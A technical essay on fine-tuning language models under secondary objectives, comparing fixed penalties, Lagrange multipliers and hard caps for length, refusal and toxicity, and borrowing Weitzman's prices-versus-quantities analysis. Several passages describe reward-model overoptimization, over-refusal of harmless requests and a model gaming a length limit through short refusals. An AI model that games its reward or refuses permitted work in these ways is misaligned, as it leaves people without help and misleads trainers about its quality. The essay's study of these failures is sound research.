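# Penalties and hard constraints for secondary objectives in model fine-tuning

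## What a secondary objective is and three ways to control it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model to make it better at something in particular, such as solving mathematics problems or giving answers that people rate as helpful. That improvement is the main objective. The trainer usually also wants the model not to give much longer replies, start refusing ordinary requests or insult anyone. Length, refusal rate and toxicity are side properties, meaning measurable features of the output that the trainer wants to keep within bounds. A secondary objective is to keep one of these properties within a stated limit.

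Trainers have three main ways to control a secondary objective. They can subtract a penalty from the score, using a coefficient chosen before training. They can let the coefficient rise and fall during training until the model meets a limit on the secondary objective, which makes the coefficient a Lagrange multiplier. Or they can impose a hard cap, so that no gain on the main objective makes up for a violation.

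### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of those answers more probable. The model does not generate its own answers for grading during this training.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer rates each one, and an update makes the better responses more probable and the worse ones less so. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts the token-by-token updates of supervised training with this judgment of whole responses, which also gives the model examples of what to avoid. The difference matters for side properties because most of them, such as length and refusal, belong to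 whole responses rather than single tokens.

Where a program can check the answer, scoring is easy: Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write such a reward as a constant for a correct response and zero for any other. Helpfulness has no such checker, so the trainer fits a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to put a number on a response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual form. If people preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for the prompt $x$, training pushes up

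$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers either response, and a lead of one point means about 73%. A cost model is the same kind of learned scorer pointed at harm, so that a higher number means a worse response.

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a model that trains against it for long enough will find responses that score well without being good. Trainers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, most often the model before this stage of training. The objective becomes the expected value of $R - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

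One update rule comes up so often in experiments on side properties that it needs a short description. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and grades them on a curve. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give the advantage of response $i$, which decides how strongly the update favors it, as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

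If two of four responses are correct, the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four are correct, the rewards are equal and there is no difference to learn from. Any penalty the trainer adds to the reward goes through the same subtraction, so it affects training only to the extent that it differs between responses to the same prompt.

### Why side properties drift

When the trainer rewards only the main objective, nothing constrains the side properties, and response length can change a lot. Li and colleagues used plain GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, against a reward model for chat quality. Its score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 90.6, and its average response doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved on that benchmark, but on AlpacaEval its responses grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while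 its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Lambert traces the added length to human raters, who on average prefer longer and more complete answers. A reward model learns this preference, and training against it passes the preference on to the fine-tuned model.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make a model's responses longer or shorter, and the direction is hard to predict. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, its responses got shorter on the hard competition problems of AIME24 (from 13,213 tokens to 11,079) but longer on the easier MATH500 set (from 3,994 to 5,006). *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that plain GRPO drove response length almost to zero, while a richer reward without a length penalty made it grow uncontrollably.

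There are at least two mechanisms behind this. *Cliff* (2026) derives that GRPO pushes toward longer responses exactly when the correct responses in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. On that account, GRPO only amplifies a correlation already in the model's samples, and padding an answer earns no extra reward. This is reassuring when the reward is correctness, but not when it comes from a learned scorer that rates longer responses higher simply for being longer. The other mechanism is that GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so a token in a short response carries more weight than a token in a long one. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), correct responses then push the model toward shorter responses and incorrect ones push it toward longer responses, although in GRPO the two roughly balance and the effect is modest.

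Refusal can also drift in either direction. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two safety-trained models, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, though the decline was smaller than after training on harmful data. The opposite failure is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because of the verb, though he attributes this as much to data guidelines and deployment settings as to the training method.

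The wording of the safety data considerably affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models whose safety examples contained a statement of refusal, a rationale for it, or both. Across four model families, models whose safety examples contained only rationales complied far more often with harmless requests that look harmful, and still refused most harmful ones. The other models complied less often with the harmless requests even with "Let's think step by step" in their prompts.

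The evidence for toxicity is less direct. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives an answer that a judge model rates unsafe. Safety training brings this rate close to zero. Fine-tuning on harmless data then typically raises it sharply, and in earlier experiments that the paper cites, it leveled off at its new height after as few as 100 examples. This supports the toxicity case only by analogy, because helping with a harmful request is different from being abusive to an ordinary user. Still, politeness can probably wear off too, as other effects of earlier training do.

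The KL penalty does not solve the problem, because it penalizes a change that makes answers clearer as much as an equally large change that makes them longer. Pan and colleagues report that it has not been enough on its own to prevent exploitation of the reward model. A trainer who cares about length has to include it explicitly in the optimization problem.

### The constrained problem

The direct way to do that is to state the limit:

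$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ a prompt, $y$ the model's response, $r$ the reward on the main objective and $c$ the cost, which measures the side property. The limit $d$ has the same units as $c$. A model is feasible if it meets every limit, and the goal is to find the best feasible model. For a yes-or-no property such as toxicity, $c$ equals 1 when the response has the property and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the rate at which responses have the property.

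Because the constraint uses an expectation, the limit applies to the average. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a method for shortening the output of reasoning models, takes $c$ to be the number of tokens and limits its mean over all prompts, because an olympiad problem needs more tokens than simple addition. The limit also reduces performance on the main objective. In the experiments of *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which pair a reward model with a cost model, loosening the limit on cost raised the helpfulness score and lowered the harmlessness score.

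### Three treatments in one line each

A fixed penalty replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)], \qquad \lambda \text{ chosen before training}.$$

The formula no longer includes the limit $d$. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) stresses that the coefficient sets the exchange rate between reward and cost, and only indirectly determines the model's final cost. A rectified penalty restores the limit by penalizing only the excess above it, $\max(0, c-d)$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) has a version for averages, in which a fixed coefficient applies only when the mean cost of a batch of responses exceeds $d$.

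With a Lagrange multiplier the line becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ now changes during training, rising while the mean cost is above the limit and falling while it is below. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* shows a run of 20 training steps in which the multiplier rose at first, then fell once the model's cost had dropped below the limit.

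A hard cap on individual responses removes the reward from any response that breaks it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{c(x,y) \le d\}\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues list one such method, ThinkPrune, which gives a reward of 1 to a response that is correct and within the length limit, and 0 to any other. A correct answer one token over the limit therefore gets the same reward as a wrong one. The formula assumes that rewards are never negative. If a reward model gives negative scores, a response that breaks the limit could score higher than one that meets it. Because the limit applies to each response separately, it is also stricter than a limit of the same size on the mean. A trainer who wants to cap the mean can instead block any update that would push the model over the cap.

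All three families appear in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which concerns agents that must finish a task within a spending budget. It observes that a fixed coefficient on overspending penalizes how far an agent goes over budget but not how often. Its alternative limits the probability of overspending, with a separate multiplier for each budget, and a further variant adds the fixed penalty. The families can therefore be combined, and in practice the boundaries between them are not very clear.

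### Why a multiplier belongs with the constraints

The trainer chooses something different with each method, so it is misleading to group the fixed penalty and the multiplier together as penalties and set the hard cap apart. The two are closely related, though. Both subtract some number times the cost, which makes them indistinguishable within a single training step. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the multiplier method with the multiplier's step size set to zero.

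A toy calculation shows the difference between a fixed penalty and an adjustable multiplier. Suppose that helpfulness grows with mean length $L$ as $k \ln L$, so that every doubling of length adds the same amount. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per token, $k \ln L - \lambda L$ is largest at $L = k/\lambda$. A trainer who believes that $k = 2$ and wants 400 tokens sets $\lambda$ to 0.005. If $k$ is really 3, the fixed penalty leads to a mean length of 600 tokens. A multiplier that starts at 0.005 rises while the mean length is above 400, and settles at 0.0075, where the length is back at 400.

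A fixed penalty keeps the weight on length constant and lets the length vary, while a multiplier adjusts the weight until the length meets the limit the trainer set. Liu and colleagues describe a rising multiplier as raising the "effective price of tokens", though the trainer never has to choose that price. The value at which the multiplier settles is a shadow price, which is roughly the reward lost by tightening the limit by one more token.

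Lambert notes that early implementations of the KL penalty adjusted its coefficient during training to hit a target amount of KL, while most current ones keep the coefficient fixed. Fixing the coefficient is like setting a price, and targeting an amount of KL is like setting a quantity. The economist Martin Weitzman analyzed this choice in 1974, asking which is better when costs are uncertain.

### A running example

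For example, a trainer might want to raise an assistant's helpfulness ratings while keeping mean reply length to at most 400 tokens, refusals to at most 2% of harmless requests, and toxic replies to at most 0.1% of all replies. The constrained problem then has three costs: the token count, with $d = 400$; a refusal score (1 if the model refuses, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over harmless requests only, with $d = 0.02$; and a toxicity score (1 if the reply is toxic, 0 if it isn't), with $d = 0.001$.

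Fixed penalties require three coefficients in three different units. If the trainer subtracts 0.005 from the reward per token and 5 per refusal, one refusal weighs as much as a thousand tokens, whether or not the trainer intended that. With multipliers, the trainer sets the limits at 400, 0.02 and 0.001, and training finds the coefficients. Hard caps suit some of these limits better than others. Giving zero reward to a toxic reply is straightforward, but doing the same for every reply over 400 tokens would rule out a 900-token answer to a difficult question that needs it, even if the other replies were short enough to keep the mean at 250.

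The limits also interact. If all requests are harmless and a model's ordinary replies average 440 tokens, which is over the length limit, the model could meet that limit by refusing one request in ten with a 30-token apology. Mean length would drop to 399 tokens, and only the limit on refusals would rule out this behavior.

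## Stating the limit before choosing a method

A trainer who writes down limits of 400 tokens, 2% and 0.1%, as in the running example, has already made several decisions. These include whether each number is binding or only a goal, whether it applies to the average reply or to every reply, what it is based on, and whether the property also needs a bound on the other side. It helps to settle these questions before choosing a penalty, a multiplier or a cap, because each method enforces only the limit that the trainer gives it.

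### Preference or requirement

Ramirez and colleagues start by asking what kind of property the trainer wants, before choosing an algorithm. If the trainer wants to discourage a property or trade it off against the main objective, it is a preference, and a penalty suits it. If the property has to stay above, below or within a meaningful threshold, it is a requirement, and the trainer should write it as a constraint. A model that violates a constraint is inadmissible however well it does on the main objective, although in practice people often tolerate small numerical violations.

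A trainer can apply the test by imagining a model that exceeds the limit but is otherwise very attractive. If the plan sets a limit of 400 tokens on average, this could be a model that averages 430 and gets by far the best helpfulness ratings. The limit is a preference if the trainer would gladly release that model, and a requirement if the trainer would have to reject it because the serving budget cannot cover the extra length.

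The distinction also affects accountability. When the limit is part of the problem, moving it from 2% to 4% means editing a number that everyone on the project understands. With a fixed penalty, a trainer can relax the limit by the same amount by lowering the coefficient on refusals from 5 to 3, which looks like ordinary tuning in the training log. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a requirement expressed as a penalty is easier to relax, deprioritize or obscure for even modest gains on the main objective. This can happen without bad faith, since adjusting coefficients is a normal part of the job.

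This argument is about how teams work and does not rest on an experiment. Much of the accountability comes from the written limit, whichever method enforces it. A team that uses a fixed penalty would keep most of that accountability if it reported the refusal rate against a written limit after every run. A written limit is also easier to reuse than a penalty coefficient, because 400 tokens means the same thing for a small model and a large one, while a coefficient that works for one may fail on the other.

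Ramirez and colleagues concede that some quantities are better penalized. Their examples are regularizers, soft preferences and proxies without a clear threshold, for which a constraint would impose a stricter limit than the problem warrants. A classifier's formality score is probably one of these quantities, because hardly anyone could say why 0.62 is acceptable and 0.60 is not. KL divergence from the reference model is usually another, because trainers rarely have a reason to insist on a particular value.

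### Which statistic the limit applies to

A requirement needs a statistic as well as a number. There are four common choices, with $c$ again standing for the cost:

| The limit applies to | Condition | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The average | $\mathbb{E}[c] \le d$ | Bad responses that good ones offset |
| Each response | $c \le d$ every time | No violations |
| The fraction of bad cases | $P(c > \tau) \le \alpha$ | A share $\alpha$ of violations, however severe |
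| The change from a reference model | Any of the above, applied to $c - c_{\text{ref}}$ | Faults that the reference model already had |

A limit on the average suits a property whose effects add up. One reply of 700 tokens and one of 100 take about as much compute to generate as two of 400, so a trainer with a compute budget has no reason to care how the tokens are spread across replies.

Limiting average harm is a common approach, but it can allow individual responses to be harmful. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, limits the mean score from a cost model that scores unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out that very safe responses can then offset unsafe ones, which they call "safety compensation". For example, two responses with costs of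 −10 and 5 have an average cost of −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

They also show the effect in training. They took a model whose average cost was within the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, because the limit was already met. The number of unsafe responses fell when they replaced each cost with $\max(0, c)$, the same step that turns an ordinary penalty into a rectified one. A very safe response then counts as zero, so it cannot offset an unsafe one. In the example with two responses, the average becomes 2.5, which is over the limit.

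Compensation can happen only when scores can fall well below the limit. The running example's limits on refusal and toxicity avoid this problem because each reply is scored yes or no. The toxicity limit would no longer avoid it if the trainer averaged a classifier's raw scores instead of first deciding which replies are toxic.

Even when costs cannot be negative, an average can conceal a group of bad cases. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove this with a short construction. Their cost is degradation: how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of the desired safe answer to a prompt, compared with the model before fine-tuning. Let a share $\alpha$ of prompts degrade by $\tau + \eta$, where $\tau$ is the largest acceptable degradation and $\eta$ is some positive excess, and let the rest not degrade at all. The mean is then

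$$\alpha(\tau + \eta) + (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 = \alpha(\tau + \eta).$$

Suppose the trainer limits the mean to 0.02 and considers anything above $\tau = 0.1$ unacceptable. If 5% of prompts degrade by 0.4 each, the mean is $0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$, and the model meets the limit. The safe answer becomes about a third less likely on those prompts, since $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$, but the mean is equivalent to only a 2% drop.

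If costs are never negative, the share of prompts with a cost of at least $\tau$ is at most the mean cost divided by $\tau$, by Markov's inequality. A mean of 0.02 therefore allows up to 20% of prompts to degrade by 0.1 or more. To guarantee through the mean alone that at most 5% do, the trainer would have to lower the limit to 0.005, which would also rule out many harmless small changes. The inequality doesn't apply when some degradations are negative, which happens when fine-tuning makes safe answers more likely. If 95% of prompts improve by 0.02 each, the other 5% can degrade by 0.78 each and the mean degradation is still 0.02.

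Entesari and Fazlyab limit the fraction directly, requiring that at most a share $\alpha$ of safety prompts degrade by more than $\tau$. Their main experiments set $\tau$ to 0.1 and $\alpha$ to 0.05, and enforce the limit by correcting updates that would break it. The trainer has to justify both numbers, and all degradations beyond $\tau$ count equally, so a prompt that degrades by 0.11 counts the same as one that degrades by 5. If a few extreme failures matter more than many mild ones, it makes sense to add a second limit with a higher $\tau$ and a smaller $\alpha$.

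Measuring change from a reference model separates the damage done by fine-tuning from the difficulty of the prompt, but it doesn't count anything the reference model was already doing wrong. Entesari and Fazlyab started from a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B, and a classifier flagged its responses to 79% of their test prompts as harmful. A fine-tuned model could match that rate and still satisfy a limit on change. Such a limit makes sense on its own when the reference model is already acceptable. Otherwise, the trainer also needs an absolute limit.

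A limit on every single response comes closest to what people mean by "never". *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* explains that this problem is hard to solve with neural networks because every possible response would have to stay below the limit, so earlier work limited the average instead. A model that samples its answers also gives some probability, however small, to a huge number of bad ones, so training alone cannot guarantee "never". A trainer who needs that guarantee has to add something outside the model, such as a cutoff that ends generation at 400 tokens.

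Later methods have tried other replacements for the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions one that constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a required level of confidence that the limit holds, so compliance is checked with a statistical test.

### Where the number comes from

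The easiest limits to defend come from a budget. If a server generates 50 tokens per second and a reply must finish within eight seconds, each reply can have at most 400 tokens. If a service sends a million replies a day and can pay for 400 million output tokens, the limit is again 400 tokens, but it applies only to the mean length. Someone who remembers only the number could easily enforce the wrong kind of limit.

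Contracts and regulations sometimes specify both the statistic to limit and its threshold. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025, requires that at least 90% of sampled model outputs contain none of 31 listed risks. This limits the fraction of bad cases to $\alpha = 10\%$. The standard defines model-generated content as unprocessed output directly from the model, so a provider cannot meet the limit by filtering out bad outputs.

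A figure like this is a minimum, and a trainer may well want to do better. It also means little without the prompts and scoring rules used to measure it, because the same model can have a very low rate of bad outputs on everyday questions and a high one on questions written to provoke them. A trainer who adopts the 90% figure therefore has to use the same test.

For some quantities, no budget or rule sets the limit, so the trainer has to look for a turning point by experiment. The best-known case is a limit on the reward itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second, proxy reward model on its labels. Optimizing a language model too far against the proxy can lower the language model's gold score. If trainers knew where the decline began, they could cap the proxy score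 there.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to do this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They use "proxy point" to mean the reward score beyond which true quality falls. They trained GPT-2, already old and small at the time, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One of the two rewards, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line a person wrote, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity. When they trained the model on either reward alone, this average rose at first and then fell.

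The two rewards interacted. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the quality scores as a function of both rewards, and its peak was not at the pair of proxy points they had found separately. Limits taken from the joint peak worked better. Finding the thresholds took ten training runs, and even a 10% change in them affected quality. When they were 10% lower, quality improved faster early on but leveled off at a lower value. Raising them by 10% led training to push the rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered. The researchers also developed a search that adjusts the thresholds within a single longer run, which saved a lot of computation. Both methods require some access to the true measure of quality.

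This use of a limit reverses the usual problem by making the rewards the constraints and closeness to the original model the objective. The variant that held both rewards at their proxy points did slightly better than one that only required them to reach at least those points. A third variant kept the ordinary combined reward and only stopped each component from exceeding its proxy point. It did worse than the other two, which Moskovitz and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

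A later test was less encouraging. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reimplemented the best variant as a baseline for their own method, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a gold reward model as the judge. They made three changes:

- A single learned reward model replaced the METEOR and intent rewards.
- They measured the turning point several times and used the most conservative value.
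- They kept the multiplier between −1 and 1 by clipping it, because the smooth function in the original reacted too slowly in their shorter runs.

The constraint held the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing and response length varied unpredictably. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimization begins. A plausible reason is that many different responses get the same proxy score, so training can move from better ones to worse ones without changing the score. This result calls for some caution because they were testing a modified version of a competitor to their own method. Still, I would not expect a threshold on a learned reward to be as dependable as one on tokens.

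The turning point may be more useful as a signal to stop. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes indicators for halting training before quality collapses. Moskovitz and colleagues note that this is harder with several rewards, because each stops being a good guide at a different value and no single stopping time suits them all. A reward-model score also seems similar to proxies that lack a clear threshold, which Ramirez and colleagues would rather penalize than constrain. A trainer who limits the score anyway should keep measuring true quality during the run.

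### Bounds on both sides

A property needs a limit in each direction that training could push it too far. Reward models often push length up, so it needs a maximum number of tokens. That maximum pushes length down, but replies too short to be useful already score lower on helpfulness, so a minimum is usually unnecessary. The refusal rate can drift too far in either direction, and both failures matter, so it needs both a minimum and a maximum.

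The Chinese standard covers both refusing and answering. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and it must answer all others. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the test draws 300 questions from each of two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The two banks are needed because a good model and a useless one can have the same overall refusal rate. A model that refuses 285 of the harmful questions and 15 of the harmless ones barely passes both tests, and its overall refusal rate is 50%. A model that refuses 150 of each has the same overall rate but fails both tests. Refusal therefore needs a separate limit for each bank, with its own penalty or multiplier.

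When an upper and a lower bound apply to the same prompts, the trainer can choose a range or a single target. A target suits the proxy points of Moskovitz and colleagues, where falling short and overshooting both reduce quality. The target's multiplier must be allowed to go negative so that training can push the property in either direction. For most side properties a range is more sensible, since there is no benefit in forcing a model that averages 350 tokens back up to 400.

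### The running example as a specification

The assistant's original three limits did not cover harmful requests, so a model that answered every harmful request could have passed. The specification below adds a minimum refusal rate of 95%, a figure taken from the Chinese test. The sources in the last column are illustrative.

| Property | Measured on | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | All replies | Mean of at most 400 tokens | Serving budget |
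| Over-refusal | Harmless requests | At most 2% refused | Customer contract |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Clearly harmful requests | At least 95% refused | Regulatory test |
| Toxicity | All replies | At most 0.1% toxic | Company policy |
| Distance from the reference model | All replies | None; KL penalty | Preference |

The trainer expresses the minimum refusal rate in the form $\mathbb{E}[c] \le d$ by counting failures, where $c$ is 1 when the model answers a harmful request and 0 when it refuses, and $d$ is 0.05. All four limits are absolute, so a poor reference model does not loosen them. For refusal and toxicity, the specification should also name the classifier and its cutoff, because a more lenient classifier would loosen the limit even if $d$ stayed the same.

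The length limit covers all replies, including refusals, because they also count toward the budget. If the model whose ordinary replies average 440 tokens refuses the permitted 2% of harmless requests with a 30-token apology, its mean reply length on harmless requests falls only to about 432 tokens, so it has to write shorter answers to reach 400.

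## Choosing a price or a quantity when costs are uncertain

The specification limits the assistant's replies to a mean of 400 tokens, but before training nobody knows how much the shorter replies will reduce helpfulness. If they reduce it a lot, a mean of 450 tokens might be a better compromise. If they barely reduce it, the mean might as well be 300. A fixed penalty adjusts the length automatically in both cases, while the limit stays at 400.

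Regulators have the same choice with pollution. They can tax emissions and let factories decide how much to cut, or order a particular cut and accept whatever it costs. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), derived a formula for determining which policy does better on average. He saw no general reason to prefer either, though he thought economists tended to favor prices and other people direct orders.

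### The planner and the producer

Weitzman's model has a planner, a producer and a single good. Producing an amount $q$ costs $C(q)$ and brings benefits $B(q)$, both in money. The good has to be something desirable, so for pollution $q$ stands for cleaner air. Each further unit costs more than the last and brings less benefit. In other words, the marginal cost $C'(q)$ rises with $q$ and the marginal benefit $B'(q)$ falls. The best amount, $q^*$, is where they meet:

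$$B'(q^*) = C'(q^*) = p^*.$$

The planner can order the producer to make $q^*$ units, or pay $p^*$ per unit and let the producer choose the amount. With the price, the producer earns $p^*q - C(q)$ and increases production until the next unit would cost more than $p^*$, which happens at $q^*$. For example, if marginal cost is $0.2q$ and marginal benefit is $1 - 0.05q$, they meet at $q^* = 4$, where both equal 0.8. The producer makes 4 units whether the planner orders 4 units or pays 0.8 per unit.

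A planner who knows both curves can therefore set either a price or a quantity. This depends on marginal cost rising with output. Otherwise, there may be no price at which the producer makes the desired amount. A penalty coefficient can fail in the same way.

### What uncertainty changes

Now suppose the planner knows the costs only approximately. The producer will discover the true costs during production, but the planner has to set a price or a quantity before then. The planner may also be unsure of the benefits, and Weitzman assumes at first that the two uncertainties are unrelated.

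The best quantity to order, $\hat q$, is the one where expected marginal benefit equals expected marginal cost. Near $\hat q$, Weitzman approximates both curves with quadratics:

$$C(q) \approx a + (C' + \alpha)(q - \hat q) + \tfrac{1}{2}C''(q - \hat q)^2,$$

$$B(q) \approx b + (B' + \beta)(q - \hat q) + \tfrac{1}{2}B''(q - \hat q)^2.$$

Here $C'$ and $B'$ are the expected marginal cost and marginal benefit at $\hat q$, where they are equal. $C'' > 0$ is the slope of marginal cost, and $B'' < 0$ is the slope of marginal benefit. $a$ and $b$ may be uncertain, but they do not depend on $q$, so they cancel out of the comparison. The relevant uncertainty is in $\alpha$, the amount by which marginal cost turns out higher than expected, and $\beta$, the same for marginal benefit. Both have mean zero, and $\alpha$ has variance $\sigma^2$.

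If the planner names a price $p$, the producer makes the amount at which marginal cost equals $p$:

$$C' + \alpha + C''(q - \hat q) = p.$$

The best price turns out to be the expected marginal cost, $p = C'$. Substituting it gives the producer's response:

$$q = \hat q - \frac{\alpha}{C''}.$$

When production is more expensive than expected, the producer cuts back, and the cut is larger when marginal cost is flatter. Let $x = -\alpha/C''$ be this deviation from $\hat q$. Compared with ordering $\hat q$, setting a price changes benefits minus costs by

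$$(\beta - \alpha)\,x + \tfrac{1}{2}(B'' - C'')\,x^2.$$

To average this, note that $\beta x$ averages zero because $x$ depends only on the cost shock, which is unrelated to $\beta$. The term $-\alpha x$ equals $\alpha^2/C''$ and averages $\sigma^2/C''$, while $x^2$ averages $\sigma^2/C''^2$. The average advantage of a price over a quantity is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{C''} + \frac{(B'' - C'')\,\sigma^2}{2C''^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,(B'' + C'')}{2C''^2}.$$

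A price is better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, which makes $\Delta$ positive, and a quantity is better when marginal benefit is steeper. The size of the uncertainty affects how much the choice matters, but not which method is better.

The formula combines a gain and a loss from setting a price. The producer saves money by making more when production is cheap and less when it is expensive, but the extra units in cheap times are worth less than the units missing in expensive times. As Weitzman (2018) summarizes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, setting a price stabilizes marginal cost and lets the quantity vary, while setting a quantity stabilizes the quantity and lets marginal cost vary.

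Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula. Neither method adjusts to new information about benefits, so an error in estimating them does equal harm under both. The expected benefit still affects which price or quantity to choose.

### Applying the model to fine-tuning

Weitzman had factories and large organizations in mind. No published work seems to apply his formula to fine-tuning, so the following mapping is only an interpretation.

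| Weitzman's model | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Amount produced, $q$ | Restraint, such as tokens saved per reply |
| Cost, $C$ | Loss on the main objective |
| Benefit, $B$ | Value of the restraint |
| Planner | Trainer |
| Producer | Optimizer, the algorithm that updates the model |
| Price | Fixed penalty coefficient |
| Quantity | Limit |

To see why a fixed penalty acts as a price, suppose that the trainer expects replies to average 800 tokens without one. If the mean length is $L$, restraint is $q = 800 - L$, and a penalty of $\lambda$ per token can be rewritten as

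$$-\lambda L = \lambda q - 800\lambda.$$

The constant $800\lambda$ has no effect on training. Without it, the optimizer maximizes $\lambda$ times the number of tokens saved, minus the loss on the main objective, just as the producer maximizes $pq - C(q)$.

Weitzman's *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978) makes the mapping closer still by treating both methods as reward functions. A price is a reward proportional to output, and a quantity is a heavily weighted penalty on the squared distance from a target. Weitzman expected firms to find the most profitable output by trial and error, without needing to know their costs in advance, and reinforcement learning also works by trial and error.

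A Lagrange multiplier counts as a quantity in this mapping, because the trainer sets the limit and not the weight.

The analogy is weaker in two places. First, Weitzman's planner has to keep the chosen price or quantity for some time. Weitzman thought the comparison would no longer matter if planners could adjust it continually and producers responded at once, and a trainer who can repeat the run partly meets these conditions. Second, the formula needs costs and benefits on the same scale, so a trainer who believes that no gain in helpfulness could make up for a toxic reply cannot use it for toxicity.

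### Two worked cases

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Restraint is measured in hundreds of tokens saved per reply, and costs and benefits are in points of reward. Marginal cost rises by 0.2 points with each additional hundred tokens saved, so $C'' = 0.2$. The trainer's estimate of marginal cost is typically off by 0.3 points, so $\sigma = 0.3$. The best target is $\hat q = 4$, or a mean length of 400 tokens, and the matching price is 0.8 points per hundred tokens, or 0.008 points per token.

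With this fixed penalty, restraint varies around the target with a standard deviation of $\sigma/C'' = 1.5$, or 150 tokens. Replies average 550 tokens if marginal cost is 0.3 points higher than expected, and 250 if it is 0.3 points lower. With a limit, they average 400 in both cases.

**Nearly constant benefits.** Suppose that the only reason to save tokens is the cost of generating them. Language models have a variable operating cost for processing tokens, which Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, build into their model of how sellers set prices. To a good approximation, doubling the number of output tokens doubles the bill, so each token saved is worth about the same. With $B'' = -0.05$,

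$$\Delta = \frac{0.09 \times (-0.05 + 0.2)}{2 \times 0.04} \approx +0.17.$$

A fixed penalty is better than a hard constraint by 0.169 points per reply, whether marginal cost is high or low. If it is high, the penalty lets replies grow from 400 to 550 tokens, which gives up savings worth 1.256 points but recovers 1.425 points of helpfulness. If it is low, the penalty shortens replies from 400 to 250 tokens, which adds savings worth 1.144 points but loses 0.975 points of helpfulness.

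Climate policy is the best-known example of nearly constant marginal benefits. Five or ten years of emissions are a small fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere, so the benefit of avoiding one more ton hardly changes over that time. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997) reports a simulation of the world economy with uncertain costs, in which the best tax produced a gain of $337 billion and the best system of tradable permits produced $69 billion. Similarly, when a model's tokens take up a small share of a data center's capacity, the benefit of saving one more token hardly changes with the number already saved.

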